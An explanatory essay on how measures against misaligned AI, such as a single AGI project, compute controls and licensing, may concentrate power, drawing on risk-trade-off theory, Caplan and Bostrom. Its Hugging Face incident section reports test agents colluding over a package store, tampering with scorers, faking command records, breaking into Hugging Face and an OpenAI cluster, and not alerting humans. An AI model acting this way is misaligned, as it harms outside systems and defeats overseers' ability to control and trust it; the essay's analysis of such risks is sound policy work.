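# How measures against misaligned AI can concentrate power

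## The two risks and the measures in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) could take away most people's say over the future in two ways. AI systems might gain power that humans cannot take back, or a small group of humans might use AI to gain control over most important decisions. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed measures to stop AI systems from escaping human control. Many of these would leave fewer people in charge of the most capable AI, which might make rule by a small group more likely.

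### Who ends up with the power

The fear of an AI takeover starts from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern AI model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. They do this in part by rewarding outputs that score well, and the model can learn habits that differ from the ones they wanted. Most misalignment is small, as when a model finds a way to pass a test without doing the work. An AI takeover is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back.

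Writers on the subject often speak of "loss of control" instead. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the phrase usually refers to takeover by capable, misaligned AI, but that few of the people who use it define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted the systems they depend on. One group can also be in control of a situation in which another group has lost it.

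This last point helps distinguish takeover from power concentration, in which a small group of humans uses AI to gain control over most important decisions, with no effective check on them. After an AI takeover, no group of humans sets the goals that matter, whereas under power concentration a few people still do, and their AI systems may faithfully do what they want. Power concentration therefore doesn't require misalignment, since a perfectly obedient AI would serve a dictator as well as anyone else.

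Some cases fall between the two risks. One is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. Most of the system's users and developers never intended it, but a human benefits from it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on, includes secret loyalties among the routes to an AI-enabled coup.

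The profile's central argument is that AI weakens an old limit on power, the need for other people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone running an organization that size has to persuade a large workforce that the work is good, or at least acceptable, but a group with enough AI workers would not. The first developer to automate AI research might also quickly pull far ahead of its competitors. 80,000 Hours considers such a concentration of power uncertain, because strong commercial competition could give many groups capable AI, and rapid AI self-improvement might stall or never begin.

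80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a hypothetical scenario in which the US government, afraid of losing to China, merges all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. One company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Within a few years those advisers draft most proposals and filter most of what the other members read, and the company's executives could dictate terms to other countries. The council's members and the public lose control to the people whose AI they rely on, even though the AI systems themselves remain under human control.

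Whether misaligned AI systems took over or a few humans concentrated power, most people would have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives, and the loss could be permanent. A takeover is permanent by definition, while 80,000 Hours predicts that concentrated power could be permanent because rulers with an AI advantage would probably use it to entrench themselves. Some of the conditions that would let misaligned AI systems seize power would also let the humans who control AI systems seize it.

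### The Hugging Face incident

Misalignment is already a practical problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, issuing commands and reading the results. OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did and the reasons they gave.

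OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task tells an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into this way, so many agents had impossible tasks, which nobody had planned. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. One agent posted a request for help late on July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

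The agents worked together mostly on cheating. Within hours, they found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then joined projects to get around this check by altering the target programs, tampering with the scorer or faking the record of their own commands. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the other agents.

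The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 of the agents took part, looking for clues to how the scorer worked. On July 11 they gained the ability to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and by early the next morning they had reached private database records and code repositories. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the flag. The agents could have passed days earlier by handing it in.

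The investigators inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task. One of them then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally affected what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But no agent tried to alert a human, and a search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent had considered it.

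Deception of humans was rarer than this might suggest. At least 96 transcripts contained faked command results, but those the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the reasoning behind them was about the automated scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people included attaching a bland, false description to malicious code.

The agents' behaviour was unintended, although the design of the test explains much of it. Their job was to hack, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the purpose, and many of their tasks had no solution. But the instructions restricted each agent to one flaw in one target, and the agents' own reasoning shows that many had noticed this limit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and traces them to four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed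 impossible, unauthorised communication, and adoption of other agents' goals. It also reports that cheating of this more complex kind had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it.

The incident was far from an AI takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. But people did not bring the agents under control promptly. Agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover their activity came only on July 19. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", and so does *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, published by Planned Obsolescence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argues that a group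 of agents with the same misalignment and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and the METR investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Some of its findings are also firmer than others. The message counts come from a direct copy of the board, but the figures on motives depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that the investigators used to read transcripts too long for people to get through. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on that model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. It could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say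 it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on its own, but knowledge of why the misaligned agents did it stayed with a few people at OpenAI until the company opened its records to outsiders.

### Four families of measures

OpenAI responded by isolating its agents more tightly, monitoring them more and making its alignment requirements stricter. But one company's precautions do not bind the others, and OpenAI expects many outside models to reach comparable abilities soon. This has led to interest in measures that cover every frontier developer, meaning every company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. A countermeasure is any policy, institution or technique proposed to lower the risk of AI takeover.

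Most of the disputed countermeasures act on either compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models, or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it had never released. Nobody could do the same with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because other people would already have copies.

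The measures fall into four families:

- Centralized projects. One organisation, national or international, would alone be allowed to develop the most capable AI. With no competitor about to overtake it, it could afford to stop and fix a misaligned model.
- Compute controls. Governments would limit or track who gets large numbers of advanced chips. The strongest models take a great deal of compute to train, so this could keep careless developers from building them.
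- Closed weights and restricted access. Developers would keep weights secret and open their strongest models only to approved users. Fewer people could then strip out a model's safeguards or run it where nobody else can shut it down.
- Licensing and slowdowns. Developers would need permission or a passed safety test before going ahead, or would hold to an agreed pace, so that safety research has time to catch up. Amodei's plan for "pacing" AI development, which cites the July incident as one of its two reasons, belongs to this family.

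Each of these measures takes a choice away from someone, and most give it to someone else: the head of the project, the agency that allots the chips, the company that approves users, or the office that grants licences. The first half of the dispute is whether this concentrates power. A measure should be compared with what would happen without it, and today's distribution of power is a poor guide to that. If automation and a runaway lead would otherwise give one company most of the power, a licensing office able to hold that company back might leave power more widely spread than doing nothing would.

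The other half concerns whether the risks can be ranked one at a time, or whether a sound strategy has to compare measures by their effects on both. 80,000 Hours gives each risk its own profile, and rates AI takeover as the most pressing problem and power concentration as among the most pressing. Separate ratings are a natural way to decide where money and effort should go. But 80,000 Hours also lists, among the main arguments against working on power concentration, the possibility that concentrated power would reduce other risks from AI. If the measures that make a takeover less likely also make rule by a few more likely, someone who ranks the two risks separately and acts on the higher one may increase the other without having weighed it.

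## How a remedy for one risk can worsen another

Health and environmental regulators have long dealt with policies that reduce one danger and increase another. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener distinguish the target risk, which a policy is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the policy increases. For the disputed measures against misaligned AI, takeover is the target risk and power concentration is the countervailing risk.

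The two risks are entangled when a measure aimed at one also changes the other. The measure's cross-effect is the size and direction of that change, compared with what would happen without it. Some cross-effects are welcome. For example, a measure against AI takeover might also make power concentration less likely.

### Four types of trade-off

*What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of the book, summarises Graham's analysis of the side effects of American fuel-economy rules. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The rules also made new cars more expensive relative to old ones, so people kept their old, less efficient cars for longer. Both reactions cancelled part of the benefit. Carmakers also responded by making cars smaller, which increased drivers' and passengers' risk of injury and death in crashes.

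Graham and Wiener distinguish four types of trade-off by whether the countervailing risk is the same kind as the target risk and whether it affects the same people. The table pairs examples from their work with AI measures that might have a similar effect.

| Type | Countervailing risk | Example outside AI | Possible AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offset | Same kind, same people | Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more | A slowdown binds only careful developers, and a careless one takes the lead |
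| Substitution | Different kind, same people | Smaller cars pollute less but give less protection in crashes | A centralized project makes takeover less likely but leaves everyone subject to the people who run it |
| Transfer | Same kind, different people | One town blocks a waste incinerator, which goes to a town with less political influence | None for takeover, which would affect everyone |
| Transformation | Different kind, different people | Workers risk injury clearing up toxic waste that endangers local residents | Chip controls make takeover less likely everywhere but leave countries without chips dependent on those that have them |

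Only the substitution and the transformation involve entanglement. An offset changes only the target risk, but it still matters to the dispute because it can remove the reason for accepting more concentrated power.

Some measures, called "risk-superior" moves, avoid the trade-off by lowering both risks. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) plots protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. A curve marks the best combinations that a society can achieve with its limited resources. Moving along the curve increases protection against one risk but reduces protection against the other, while a better method moves the whole curve outwards, making more protection against both possible.

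Airbags illustrate the difference between trading one risk for another and reducing both. US regulators reported in 1997 that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A new "smart" airbag could kill fewer children and save more adults. The AI equivalent of the smart airbag might be a reliable way to find hidden goals in a model, since it could expose a secret loyalty as well as misalignment.

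Wiener argues that a policy should maximize the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in the countervailing risk. He doesn't treat a countervailing risk as a reason to reject a policy. He says some claims about side effects are exaggerated, and that risk regulation in the preceding three decades had almost surely done more good than harm.

Regulators often miss that aim because the people who bear the countervailing risk are outside their remit. An agency responsible only for preventing AI takeover would have little reason to consider the influence that foreigners lost through its decisions. Someone could be given the job of weighing all the risks together, but that could itself concentrate power. Graham and Wiener reject the idea of a "physician king", a single agency with authority to settle every trade-off. Esty considers them too cautious and prefers a small group of experts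 in the White House with authority across agencies.

### What entanglement is not

Two risks can rise together because they share a cause, even if no remedy for one worsens the other. If one developer gained a large lead in AI capabilities, its AI systems would meet less resistance if they were misaligned, and its executives would meet less resistance if they tried to seize power. A measure that shrank the lead could lower both risks, whereas a centralized project might lower the risk from misaligned AI by giving its own managers an even larger lead, which would make it easier for them to seize power.

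Reducing the chance of an AI takeover also raises the overall chance of power concentration arithmetically, because a takeover rules out power concentration. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20 per cent, and the chance of power concentration without a takeover is 10 per cent. The overall chance of power concentration is then 10 per cent of the remaining 80, or 8 per cent. A measure that halves the chance of takeover and does nothing else raises that figure to 9 per cent, because humans stay in charge in more of the possible futures. This rise is not a reason to consider the measure dangerous. A measure is a concern if it makes power concentration more likely in the futures where humans stay in charge, which would raise the 10 per cent.

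A measure's effect on power doesn't always match the motives of its supporters. Officials who sincerely feared a takeover could set up a project that left a handful of people in charge, and a company lobbying for its own profit could obtain a rule that happened to leave power widely spread. Critics of a measure may still point to motives, because a company might back a licensing rule to keep out competitors, and such companies sometimes end up steering the regulator.

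### Four tests for concentration

Whether a countermeasure concentrates power depends mainly on four questions:

- How many independent actors would still have frontier capability? Five companies that take orders from the same official count as one.
- Who could revoke the arrangement? A law that lapses unless a legislature renews it is fairly easy to end. A project is much harder to end if its directors control the strongest AI and the army has come to rely on it.
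- What access would everyone else have? A single developer that sold its best model to all comers on equal terms would leave other people with more power than one that kept the model to itself. But this is weak protection if the developer can withdraw access at will.
- How would each of these answers differ without the measure?

The last question is easy to neglect, and Wiener gives an example from toxic-waste sites. Clean-up workers would have run some risk of injury in other jobs, so only the additional injuries count as harm from the clean-up. Similarly, a rule that leaves three frontier developers concentrates power only if more than three would have survived without it.

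The answers may conflict. An international project would do badly on the first question because it would be the only developer, but it could do well on the second if several governments could each stop it. There is no formula for combining the answers. Much depends on whether a check would still work if the people in charge wanted to ignore it.

### Caplan on world government

The same kind of trade-off appeared in an older debate about world government. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan begins by asking why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, did not last. Military defeat ended Nazi rule. The Soviet and Chinese cases are more instructive, because Stalin and Mao stayed secure when their systems were performing worst and millions of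 their subjects were starving.

In Caplan's account, the weak point of totalitarian regimes was succession. Later leaders were unwilling to keep making the sacrifices that totalitarian rule required, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from making this comparison by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from the rest of the world, and its rivals would eventually overtake it.

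Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no freer society to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals. Technology might also help it stay in power. Brain scans or genetic tests could keep sceptics out of the ruling party, and life extension could keep one leader in office indefinitely.

Caplan expects a world government, if one ever forms, to start out democratic. Countries would hand over authority step by step, as European countries have done, often to deal with problems too big for any one of them. But there is at least a modest chance that such a government would later become totalitarian, with no free countries left outside it. Uniting the world to prevent a catastrophe might therefore cause a worse one.

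The chapter gives Caplan's estimates of the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

| Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| None (overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
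| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that the estimates involve guesswork, and offers them to make disagreement clearer. The jump from 0.1 to 25 per cent is central to the argument, but it doesn't exactly measure the effect of building a world government, because the 25 per cent also covers worlds that a dictator has united by conquest. The figure for a democratic union alone could be lower. The estimates also imply that Caplan gives world government at most a one-in-five chance, since a quarter of anything higher would exceed the overall 5 per cent.

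Concentrated power may also be bad at preventing disasters. People under totalitarian rule were afraid to pass on bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Graham and Wiener would call this an offset. But Caplan concedes that totalitarian regimes can be better equipped than others to deal with disasters they take seriously. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that even under a democratic world government, people harmed by its policies could not move somewhere else.

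The chapter also records two objections from Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the book's editors. The first is that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. The second is that a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world, imposing a world government without anyone's consent. Caplan replied that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this.

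Much of the case for leaving power divided depends on that reply. 80,000 Hours warns that the first developer to automate AI research might quickly pull far ahead, which assumes that the reply could fail. If so, the risk in a world of many countries would be higher than the estimated 0.1 per cent, and holding back the leader might require some of the central authority that Caplan fears.

### Bostrom on dangerous inventions

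*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough. Any science student could then destroy a city, and among billions of people some would want to. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation.

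The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. Bostrom says the default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

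Weapons that are easy to make are only one way the world could be vulnerable. A new technology might also give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, give millions of people a small reason to do damage that adds up, or carry a danger that nobody had noticed. Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligent AI as a case of powerful actors with bad incentives, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

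Bostrom considers four general remedies and finds two of them weak. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little if destructive weapons were easy to make, since a handful of people willing to use them might be enough to cause a disaster. Even halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In the paper's most extreme illustration of policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI systems monitor the recordings for suspicious activity. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would stop states from using the technology destructively or refusing to police it. The hypothesis does not require this governance to be democratic, and one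 superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would be enough.

The proposal is more troubling because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a disaster might come with only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He acknowledges that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future ruler could switch the system on. If a special interest or a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. In a footnote, he mentions that a centralized AI police force could suppress any resistance, although a ruler with such a force would have less need to kill people.

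Bostrom suggests that the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operated, which would give some protection against abuse. This bears on who can revoke an arrangement. A careful project begun in calm times might also lower the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a worse project from being started in a panic. Under the fourth test, this would count in the project's favour only if the worse project was likely.

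### Is catastrophe the default?

Caplan and Bostrom disagree about the hypothesis that, without much stronger central control, some technology would very probably devastate civilisation, but they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Caplan grants that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. Bostrom grants that surveillance and global governance could lead to tyranny. He gives no overall verdict on them and treats the case for them as roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

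Bostrom calls it an open question whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that there is none. Caplan draws the opposite lesson from history, because few past problems proved as intolerable as they had seemed. He points out that countries that did nothing special about poverty often grew rich, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved. This record is a good reason not to trust every alarm, but it is weaker evidence that no black ball exists, because a civilisation that had invented one would not have survived to record it. But Bostrom's scenarios show only that such a technology is conceivable, and his paper does not estimate how likely it is.

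They also differ over what to do while the answer is uncertain. Bostrom thinks waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. Caplan worries that if people act early and the danger turns out to be overblown, they will have built the tools of tyranny for nothing.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that surveillance and global governance are a one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter answered that Bostrom's argument is conditional and that he would agree about the dangers of totalitarianism. The commenter is right that the argument is conditional, but the essay also has a point, because Bostrom claims that the two remedies together would protect against most vulnerabilities and recommends narrower steps, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories, only as partial protection.

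For AI, the disputed premise is that takeover is likely if several developers remain free to build frontier models, and that no less centralized measure would prevent it. If Caplan's figures measured the effect of uniting the world, a world government would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. To be worth it, a world government would have to reduce the risk of some equally bad catastrophe by at least as much. Most AI countermeasures would centralize power far less, so a smaller reduction in the risk of takeover could justify them.

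## A single national or international AGI project

Of the four kinds of measures, a centralized project comes closest to a world government. Only one organisation, run by one government or by several together, would be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The government might not have to nationalise any company to run such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence. A president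 could claim so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, although the Act may not allow this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

### The safety case

Competing developers have a reason to neglect safety, because each month of caution gives a rival the chance to overtake them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. A single project could set one list of danger signs at which it would halt training, and no domestic rival would gain from the halt.

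Pauses would be most valuable once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Each system might then help build a better one, in a feedback loop often called an intelligence explosion, and people would have little time to check each new model. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has drafted a plan for a joint project of several governments. The plan, *An international project to develop AGI*, argues that pauses of a few months each could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion. A monopoly could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI while speeding up others.

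A pause achieves little if someone steals the model's weights and carries on. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, says that security staff at the major AI companies assume China's government has already penetrated those companies. The measures that might keep it out would slow a company down relative to its competitors. This account is second-hand, but a project with no domestic competitors would not have to worry about the disadvantage it describes.

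### Racing at home and abroad

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these benefits in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare a single Western project with several and find that the safety gain from having just one is smaller and less certain than it looks.

Merging the Western companies would not end all racing in the West, since teams inside one project could still compete. Regulation could also restrain a race between separate companies, so the merger's added benefit is limited to preventing the racing that regulation would not. Competition also has some good effects, because it gives companies reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Customers soon notice an unreliable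 product, but they would struggle to notice that a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

The effect of a single project on a race with China is uncertain. Pooling all Western compute might speed up American development and lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response. A large government project could also be bureaucratic and short of new ideas, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop when stopping mattered. Hadshar and Davidson guess that racing would intensify.

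Katzke and Futerman have a more basic objection to any project meant to win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing depends on two assumptions: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect the race to be disastrous, though they don't defend either one.

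A single AGI project could provoke a war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome even nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. The project would be hard to hide because of its energy use and supply chains. If spies could steal the research, the rival would keep pace, but if they could not, it would have more reason to attack.

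The same assumptions imply a greater danger of losing control. An AI system able to defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if it escaped its developers' control. An escape would also be more likely, because a lead that large implies very fast progress, with little time to work out how to control each new system. If the developers did keep control, they would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies, and a project meant to defend democracy against China could be used to end it in the country that built the system.

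A race might still be unavoidable if the states were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would build superintelligence whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman think they are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

Suppose a state believes that the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. The scores are only illustrative, and the trust required depends heavily on them. If mutual restraint scored 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50 per cent. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the type of dilemma, states might still race because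 neither could see what the other was doing.

Their solution is an agreement that each side can verify. They expect this to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives a reason to doubt that inspectors could verify limits on AI computation. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted computation from forbidden computation. Private companies also now build the strongest models as commercial products, which makes the two even harder to distinguish.

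The argument applies fully only to a project that is trying to build AGI before its rivals. A project designed to go slowly, and open enough for rivals to confirm that it was doing so, would avoid much of the danger. But the commission that advised Congress in 2024 wanted a program that would race to AGI.

### Security and secrecy

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, but they expect it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings, any of which might give a thief a way in. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. On balance, they think a single project would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill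 to steal them and would have a stronger motive to do so.

Tight security also tends to mean secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Kokotajlo argues that secrecy makes both AI takeover and power concentration more likely. He predicts that the leaders of any AGI project, public or private, would try to hide their AGI for months while using it to build stronger systems. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and could easily trust a misaligned system.

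If the system turned out to be aligned, that group could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also expects subtler temptations. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

Telling the president would not be much of a safeguard. Kokotajlo points out that even project leaders who wanted power for themselves would brief the White House early, because the president would then see a later whistleblower as a traitor. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its leaders hid it from Congress, which might have checked the project, partly because they feared losing their funding. But they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, the rival that the secrecy was meant to stop.

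Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse, but now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He would still keep the weights secret, but would have developers publish how capable their best internal models are and why they believe those models are safe. Developers would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers access for testing, and employees could publicly criticise the safety argument without permission. He concedes that this would help some bad actors and leave the final decisions with the same few people.

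The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument, since a classified project might have prevented both the company's disclosure and the outside investigation. Private companies keep secrets too, so the objection also applies to them. But a national project could use secrecy laws against its critics, and it would have no competitors able to recognise what it was doing.

### How one project would concentrate power

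Hadshar and Davidson are surer about the effect on power than about the effect on safety. They describe three mechanisms:

- No rivals. The project would collect resources that several companies would otherwise share. Few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, so its leaders could more easily build in a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.
- Less access for everyone else. Competing companies have to sell good models quickly and cheaply, or lose their customers. A monopoly could keep its best models to itself, and people outside it would go without abilities that might transform their lives.
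- Closer ties to government. There is only one president, with limited time, so several companies would each have looser ties to the White House than a single project would. The project would gain the resources of the state, and the state would become less able to act as an independent check on it.

A merger would change little if one company was going to dominate anyway. Supporters of a national project often argue that centralization is inevitable, because training will become too expensive for more than one developer, because the first developer to automate AI research will gain a lead that others can't close, or because the government will eventually intervene.

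Hadshar and Davidson reject all three arguments. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit, although competition would probably push prices down, so the revenue might have to be a good deal higher. Regulators could limit a leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Governments could contract with several companies, as they do with arms manufacturers.

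Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes more seriously the possibility that one project gets too far ahead for others to catch up. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project might be able to disarm every army and become a world government in practice. A private company would be the least likely to get that far, because its own government could monitor it and take it over by force, while a government project would face no similar restraint at home.

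Even so, the note concludes that this scenario strengthens the case for a government-led project. Company boards are not designed to govern a world power, and a last-minute government seizure of a private project would be rushed. Several democratic governments would be safer than one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. This is the best argument that a centralized project could leave power more widely spread than doing nothing would. It holds only if a runaway lead is likely, and Forethought does not claim that a multilateral project is best all things considered.

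Hadshar and Davidson think nobody should be confident that centralization would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also explain how that guess could be wrong.

| What they assume | What would prove them wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The government can help several companies to protect their weights | Only a single project could be secure enough |
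| Regulation can restrain a race between Western companies | Regulation fails |
| China would speed up in response to a merger | China could not keep up, and the American lead grew |
| No known design would reliably restrain a single project | Someone finds a robust way to share access and prevent coups |
| Power concentration matters more than the risks a merger would reduce | AI takeover, or the spread of catastrophic weapons, is likely enough to matter more |
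| A very good single project is not a realistic option | Such a project becomes achievable, or the realistic alternatives are all bad |
| Centralization is avoidable | One project will emerge whatever anyone does |

The fifth row probably explains much of the disagreement. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and someone with a much higher estimate could accept the rest of their analysis and still want a single project. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters more than the number of projects, so the fourth row deserves a closer look.

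### Holding a powerful project to its rules

One suggestion is to limit the project to safety testing and pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The project would have to give several private companies access to models almost as good as its best, which they would adapt and compete to sell. A single organisation would control the most dangerous step, but the public would still have a choice of suppliers.

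The weakness is that every supplier would depend on the project for its next model. If the project stopped sharing, the companies could not legally train a replacement. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that competing companies share access to survive, whereas a single project would do so as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse. Giving the companies their own copies of the weights would make them harder to cut off. But thieves would have more places to steal the weights from, and the copies would lose their value as the project developed better models.

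Hastings-Woodhouse relies on law instead. The report takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AGI development, and proposes seven safety features in case it does:

- Reporting rules that carry warnings from technical staff to the leadership, with protection for whistleblowers.
- Pause rules that let any technical employee halt a training run, with more senior approval for a longer pause.
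- A board of technical experts, led by civilians, with binding powers from Congress.
- Separate teams to audit the safety work and to estimate the risk.
- A division to follow foreign progress and plan for crises.
- A project to develop ways of verifying international agreements.
- Limits on the use of AI to speed up AI research.

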